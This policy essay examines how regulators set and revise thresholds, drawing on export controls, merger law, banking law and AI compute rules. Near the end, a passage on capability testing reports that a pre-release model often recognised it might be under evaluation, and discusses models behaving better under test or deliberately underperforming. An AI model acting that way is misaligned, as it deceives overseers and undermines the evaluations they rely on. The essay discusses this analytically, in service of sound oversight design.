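Officials had more trouble explaining why they chose each new number. *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines the 1996 increase. The government had relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control and that those of 7,000 MTOPS soon would be. GAO found no empirical evidence for this conclusion. The study was also supposed to assess what countries of concern could do with such machines, but its principal author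 said the data didn't exist. Officials also could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS.

Raising the limit saved work, as the number of licences issued fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. But it also left exporters, who wanted to make the sale, to judge whether a buyer was military or civilian. That judgement was difficult, and 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally.

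Congress responded with a law that requires the President to justify every increase. The justification must cover whether foreign companies sell comparable computers, all the significant military uses of computers at the new level, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO must check the justification. At first, an increase in the level at which exporters had to notify the government could take effect only six months after the President reported it. By 2006, the law required 60 days' notice before a change to the licensing limit.

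### What the auditors found

The evidence did not improve much under the new requirement. GAO criticised the justifications for the increases of 2000, 2001 and 2002, and described the last in the most detail. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, wrote to the government in August 2001 asking for a higher limit. In January 2002 the President announced an increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. To justify it, the government predicted that ten named companies would soon be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which would run at about the new limit.

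GAO contacted all ten companies in the spring and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Others planned to make one in 2003 or later, or had no plans to, because they lacked the software and saw no market for such a powerful machine. The Commerce Department had not done its own study of foreign availability. Its officials told GAO that industry had made its case informally, and senior officials said the department lacked the resources for such studies.

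The existing limit also held back few sales. In 2001 the department received only 16 applications to export computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15.

The State Department accepted some of GAO's criticisms but defended the decision, arguing that a limit on individual computers no longer worked because buyers could link cheaper machines into a cluster. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) had made much the same point, reporting that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts when the limit was 28,000. In 2002 GAO put more weight on how hard clusters were to operate, and cited a Defense Department analysis that found they did not match a single powerful machine. Both points can be true, since a cluster may be good enough for some kinds of weapons work and not for others, but no one had done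 the analysis to show which kinds.

AI regulators face a similar problem. An export limit on the performance of a single computer didn't cover what several could do together, and a threshold on a single training run doesn't cover what a model gains from distillation or longer reasoning. Regulators can't fix this by revising the number more often.

### Replacing the measure itself

Changing the unit took much longer than changing the number. The Stanford study concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was becoming a poor measure for export control. In 2002 the Commerce Department told GAO that replacing it would require changing the law. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the export provisions that Congress had passed in response to the earlier sales. The government replaced MTOPS in April 2006, after the 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates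 export controls, agreed on a new measure.

The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains what was wrong. MTOPS gave credit for simple operations that cheap chips had learned to do very quickly for video and sound, and so overstated their scientific usefulness by up to a factor of two. It arguably understated vector computers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were especially valuable for military work. The new measure counts only high-precision arithmetic and gives each type of processor a weight:

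weighted teraflops = weight × peak speed in trillions of operations per second

A computer's speed is multiplied by a weight of 0.9 if it uses vector processors and 0.3 if it doesn't. When the limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second, a vector computer needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion actual operations a second, and other computers needed one above 2.5 trillion.

An AI law could weight operations too. The EU counts operations in pre-training and reinforcement learning equally, although one in reinforcement learning can add much more capability. But somebody would have to choose the weights, and the government described its own weight of 0.3 as a rough approximation based on a range of applications.

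Officials also had to convert several lesser limits to the new unit. For each one, they found a chip whose old score was close to the old limit, calculated its score under the new formula, and rounded up. For example, a limit of 6 MTOPS was close to the score of an Intel 386, a 1980s processor, so it became 0.00001 weighted teraflops. A legislature that replaced training compute with another measure could use known models in the same way to change the unit without changing which models the law covered.

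The main limit did not keep the same coverage. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) looked at 29 computers that the government had licensed under extensive conditions since the 2002 increase. Under the new limit, 28 of them could be exported to countries such as China without a licence or conditions. Officials had not documented how they chose 0.75, so GAO could not tell why they preferred it to the other levels they considered. The Commerce and Defense departments replied that they had compared data from government, industry, universities and intelligence agencies over two years. That may well be true, but without a record of the steps, an outsider couldn't check the result.

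The most recent increase on this list was less hurried. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), the participating countries agreed in December 2021 to raise the limit from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops, because new commercial servers were about to pass the old limit and they wanted room for "a few years' growth". The United States applied the new limit in March 2023, 15 months after the agreement, and the required notice to Congress took only 60 days of that time. The largest AI training runs use about five times more compute each year, so a limit with room for three years' growth would have to start at about 125 times the compute of the largest current run, and would cover nobody when it took effect.

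In January 2025 the same bureau issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that applied to certain AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations and let the bureau adjust that figure. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the framework, so there is no record of the bureau using this power either.

Every revision in the table relaxed the controls. The companies that wanted a higher limit had sales at stake and supplied much of the evidence, and nobody had a comparable commercial reason to ask for a lower one. If a compute threshold is meant to catch a dangerous capability, an agency would have to lower it as training methods improved, and the export controls give little reason to think it would.

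### Letting a formula move the number

US merger law contains thresholds that have changed every year since 2005 without anyone having to decide that they should. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait before completing it. In 2000 Congress set the lowest threshold for the size of a deal at $50 million and tied it to gross national product, the total income of the country's residents and companies. The formula is in *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the US Code:

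threshold = $50 million × GNP in the latest fiscal year ÷ GNP in the year to September 2003

The first two adjustments raised the threshold to $53.1 million and then, in February 2006, to $56.7 million (Mondaq, *Hart-Scott-Rodino Amendments*, 2006). On 17 February 2026 it reached $133.9 million (Federal Trade Commission, *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act*, 2026). It is now 2.678 times the original figure, having grown about 4.6 percent a year since the base year. The law's other size thresholds grew by the same factor, so one that started at $200 million is now $535.5 million.

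The FTC calculates the new merger-reporting thresholds, publishes them in January, and applies them 30 days later. It doesn't have to justify them to Congress or consult companies. Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) notes that the thresholds tend to rise every year except during recessions. They can therefore fall as well as rise, unlike the export limits, which only went up.

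The formula keeps the threshold at a constant share of the economy, whether or not that is still the right size for catching harmful mergers. A company can now buy a small, promising competitor for $130 million without notifying anyone, even if the deal would harm competition more than a merger ten times as large. If such deals become more common, the formula will still raise the threshold whenever the economy grows. Congress would have to notice the problem and change the law.

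Congress tied the size thresholds to national product but the fees for filing a notification to consumer prices. An AI law would need to choose just as carefully what its threshold follows, because growth in the largest training runs would push it up and progress in training methods would push it down.

### Following the largest training run

Kumar and Manning tested a formula of this kind, which they call a "frontier-connected threshold". At the start of each quarter, a regulator would find the most compute used to train any model so far. The threshold would cover any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of that amount. If the largest run had used 10^27 operations, the threshold for the quarter would be 10^26.

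The table compares how many new models each rule would cover in a year. The figures for the fixed thresholds are the differences between Kumar and Manning's median totals for successive years. The last column gives their median for the relative threshold and the range containing 90 percent of their results.

| Year | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 | New models within a factor of 10 of the largest |
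|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 (7–35) |

With the relative threshold, a regulator could plan for about 15 new models a year instead of a number that keeps growing. A narrower band, within about a factor of three of the largest model, would cover 7 or 8 a year from 2026, and a wider one, within a factor of about 30, would cover 22 to 24.

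However, the stability results partly from Kumar and Manning's assumption that developers will go on dividing their compute among models in the same proportions. If they do, the number of models near the top can't change much, however fast compute grows. In the past, that number varied more than the medians suggest. There were 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. All four numbers were inside the ranges that the method gives for those years, but a regulator with staff for 11 models would have struggled with 19.

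The merger formula also uses national product, which government statisticians publish and no single company can change much. This formula depends on the largest training run, which belongs to one developer, who may be the only one to know its size. If that developer trained a model with 10^28 operations when the previous record was 10^27, the threshold would jump from 10^26 to 10^27 and release most of its competitors from their duties. Using the third-largest run as the reference would make the threshold less sensitive to one project. A published threshold would also reveal a trade secret, because anyone could multiply it by ten to learn how much compute the leader had used.

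Developers could also avoid the rules by delaying a training run. If the threshold grew fivefold a year, it would rise by about half every quarter. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations when the threshold was 10^26 could wait until the next quarter, when the threshold would be about 1.5 × 10^26. A three-month delay would be a disadvantage in a competitive market, but a much smaller one than training a weaker model.

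Kumar and Manning leave open whether a relative threshold is better than a fixed one. They point out that the answer depends on whether the danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't lose that ability when a competitor trains a larger model. A relative threshold therefore suits a law about the leading models, such as California's, better than a law meant to prevent a particular kind of harm.

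### Regulating the company

Banking law in the United States bases a cutoff on the size of the institution. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied stricter federal standards to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. These included tests of whether a bank could survive a severe recession and rules on how much cash it must be able to raise quickly. In May 2018, the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the general threshold to $250 billion, but the Federal Reserve could still apply the standards to banks with $100 billion or more if it judged this necessary.

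The increase was much larger than growth alone would explain. At the merger thresholds' average rate of 4.6 percent a year, $50 billion would have become about $72 billion over those eight years. Congress raised the cutoff further because it had decided that mid-sized banks did not need the same supervision as the largest ones.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. Its parent company had about $212 billion in assets at the end of 2022, which was above the old threshold and below the new one. The Federal Reserve's own review that April blamed the bank's management first, but also found that the lighter rules adopted after the 2018 law and a less assertive approach to supervision had hindered effective oversight. The threshold was not the only cause, because the Federal Reserve had the power to apply stricter standards below $250 billion, and its supervisors had found problems at the bank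 but did not get them fixed in time.

The bank had also roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, faster than regulators could phase in the rules for larger banks. AI companies can grow even faster, so a law based on last year's revenue or spending may not apply to a new developer until after it has trained its first dangerous model.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a similar approach for AI in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute. They would regulate the large companies that develop the most advanced models, identified by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research and development. They argue for this partly because many risks come from how a company works rather than from any single model. A company may use an unreleased model for its own research or fail to protect its methods from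 theft, and neither depends on how much compute went into one training run.

This approach avoids several difficulties in measuring compute. A company's accountants already record its spending, and the total doesn't depend on whether the company counts synthetic data or splits a training run among several data centres. Reasoning models are also less of a problem, because money that a developer moves from pre-training to reinforcement learning still counts towards the total. A university that trains one large model doesn't acquire duties meant for a company with thousands of staff.

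A revenue cutoff covers different companies from a spending cutoff. California and New York place the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company that spends billions on research before selling anything would meet a spending cutoff but not a revenue one. A large retailer with modest AI spending would meet the revenue cutoff, but it would have no duties unless it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, which both states also require.

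A spending threshold still has to change as prices and technology do. It also misses a small company that finds a cheap way to build a capable model, or one that distils a competitor's. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is most convincing if the main danger comes from the largest developers. If the danger spreads to small developers as training gets cheaper, a company's size is a worse guide than its model's compute, because a law based on company size would not cover a large model built by a small company.

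### Companies that sign up

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets no thresholds. It is a set of voluntary commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) According to a Reuters report of December 2026, the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

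People can tell whom the accord covers without estimating how much compute a training run used. The accord also includes Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips that others train on and which a law about model developers might treat as a minor case. The government and the companies can change the terms without a vote in Congress if they all agree.

The accord covers only companies that chose to join. A seventh developer that trains an equally powerful model has no duties under it, and neither does a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek. The signatories also helped decide what they would be held to. The first deadline is some weeks away, in early December, so there is no record yet of whether they keep their commitments or what the government does if one does not. A law that named companies could be compulsory, but a legislature would have to amend it each time a new developer caught up.

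### Testing what the model can do

A law can define the models it covers by their dangerous capabilities instead of by a proxy, much as the functional approach in space law depends on what a vehicle does instead of how high it is. *Legal Considerations* distinguishes two ways to write such a definition. One sets specific, measurable criteria, which may need frequent updates and so suit an agency's regulations. The other describes the capability in general terms and leaves the details to whoever applies the law, which is more common in a statute.

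The EU's AI Act mostly takes the general route. When the European Commission considers putting a model below 10^25 operations in the systemic-risk class, it has to take into account the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computation used for training, or related figures such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
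- results on tests of its capabilities, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
- the number of registered end users

Only the test results measure capability directly. The first three criteria describe what went into the model, and the last two describe how many people use it. The annex's figure of 10,000 business users is another round number that will also become outdated. The Act doesn't set weights or a passing score, so a developer can't work out in advance whether the Commission will designate its model. But this lets the Commission respond to a new kind of danger without changing the law, though it doesn't appear to have done so yet.

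American export controls provide a longer record of a law that requires officials to assess capabilities. Since 1998 the President has had to report all the militarily significant uses of computers at each proposed limit. GAO found in 1998, 2000, 2002 and 2006 that officials had not properly assessed those uses or their consequences. In 2006 the Defense Department, which had not asked Congress to remove the requirement, replied that a complete list was impractical because there were too many military applications, they were too varied, and the technology was changing too fast.

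The officials had a point, because there was no obvious speed at which computers became militarily useful. In 2002 computers at or below the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS could already meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing needs. Usefulness also depended on the buyer. A 1998 Energy Department study, which GAO cites, concluded that India and Pakistan could probably make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS for their nuclear programmes after their weapons tests that May, because they now had data to work with.

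An AI model's danger depends on its users in the same way. It also depends on the tools they connect to it and how long they let it reason, so a test has to assume some combination of these. If the test gives the model fewer tools than a determined attacker would, it will underestimate the danger.

### How many tests are enough?

Dangerous behaviour may also be rare, which makes it expensive to find. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in a fraction p of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability that a tester sees no success in n attempts is

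(1 − p)^n

For a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, 100 tests would miss the danger 37 percent of the time:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Reducing that to 5 percent takes about 300 attempts. A regulator checking ten kinds of harm would need 3,000, and testing quickly becomes expensive if each attempt involves hours of work by an AI agent and an expert to judge the result. A malicious user needs only one success and may be able to try thousands of times. By contrast, a developer can calculate a model's training compute once, from records it already keeps.

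More attempts don't help if the model behaves differently under test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported in December 2026 that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and a model may behave better if it suspects a test. In capability tests, the worry is that it might deliberately do worse. The 96 percent figure doesn't show that this model hid any abilities, but a low capability score is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a model that can't recognise a test.

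A high score on a capability test is more trustworthy than a low one, because a model can deliberately underperform but can't easily fake a working cyberattack. Capability tests are therefore better at bringing a model into a regulated class than at letting it out. The AI Act relies on evidence for both, since developers of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations can try to show that their models pose no systemic risk.

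### Comparing the four approaches

The table compares the approaches by how easily a developer can tell whether the law applies, how fast the cutoff can change, who can influence it, and what legal power it needs.

| Approach | Certainty for developers | Speed of revision | Exposure to lobbying | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency revises the number | High until the next revision | Months, if the agency acts | At every revision | Explicit power to change the number, and ideally the measure |
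| Formula moves the number | High if the index is public; lower if it follows a secret training run | Automatic | Mostly when legislators choose the formula | Little discretion to delegate |
| Law covers companies by size | High, from company accounts | Years, if only the legislature can act | Whenever legislators reopen the law | None for a fixed figure; some for exceptions |
| Law tests capabilities | Low before the model exists | Immediate for one model; slower for the tests themselves | Over the choice of tests and each decision | Broad power to judge individual cases |

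The formula is the only one of these options that keeps a number current when nobody acts. An agency may be able to change the number within months, but it may also leave it alone, as with the EU's 10^25 threshold. The limit in the export controls stayed more current because companies kept asking for increases, but their pressure also influenced where it was set.

When a formula updates the cutoff, most lobbying happens at the start. Companies affected by merger law had good reason to care about the original $50 million threshold and the choice of index, but have since had little to gain from disputing the FTC's arithmetic. Capability tests leave the most room for continued argument, because the developer knows its model better than the regulator does and can dispute the choice of test, the conditions and the interpretation each time.

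The four approaches also require different amounts of trust in officials. A formula leaves an agency almost nothing to decide and a court little to review, while a power to judge capabilities leaves the agency a great deal to decide. *Legal Considerations* explains that in the United States, a regulation can clarify a statutory definition but generally can't override it. If Congress wrote a threshold of 10^26 operations into a law without authorizing an agency to change it, the agency could explain how to count the operations but couldn't choose another number.

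The export controls show that this applies to the unit as well. Congress had written its reporting requirement around the old measure of computer speed, and the Commerce Department believed in 2002 that it couldn't replace that measure on its own. The government replaced it in 2006, after reporting to Congress. The law that the Bureau of Industry and Security cited in 2023 still referred to the "composite theoretical performance level", which the bureau had stopped using 17 years earlier.
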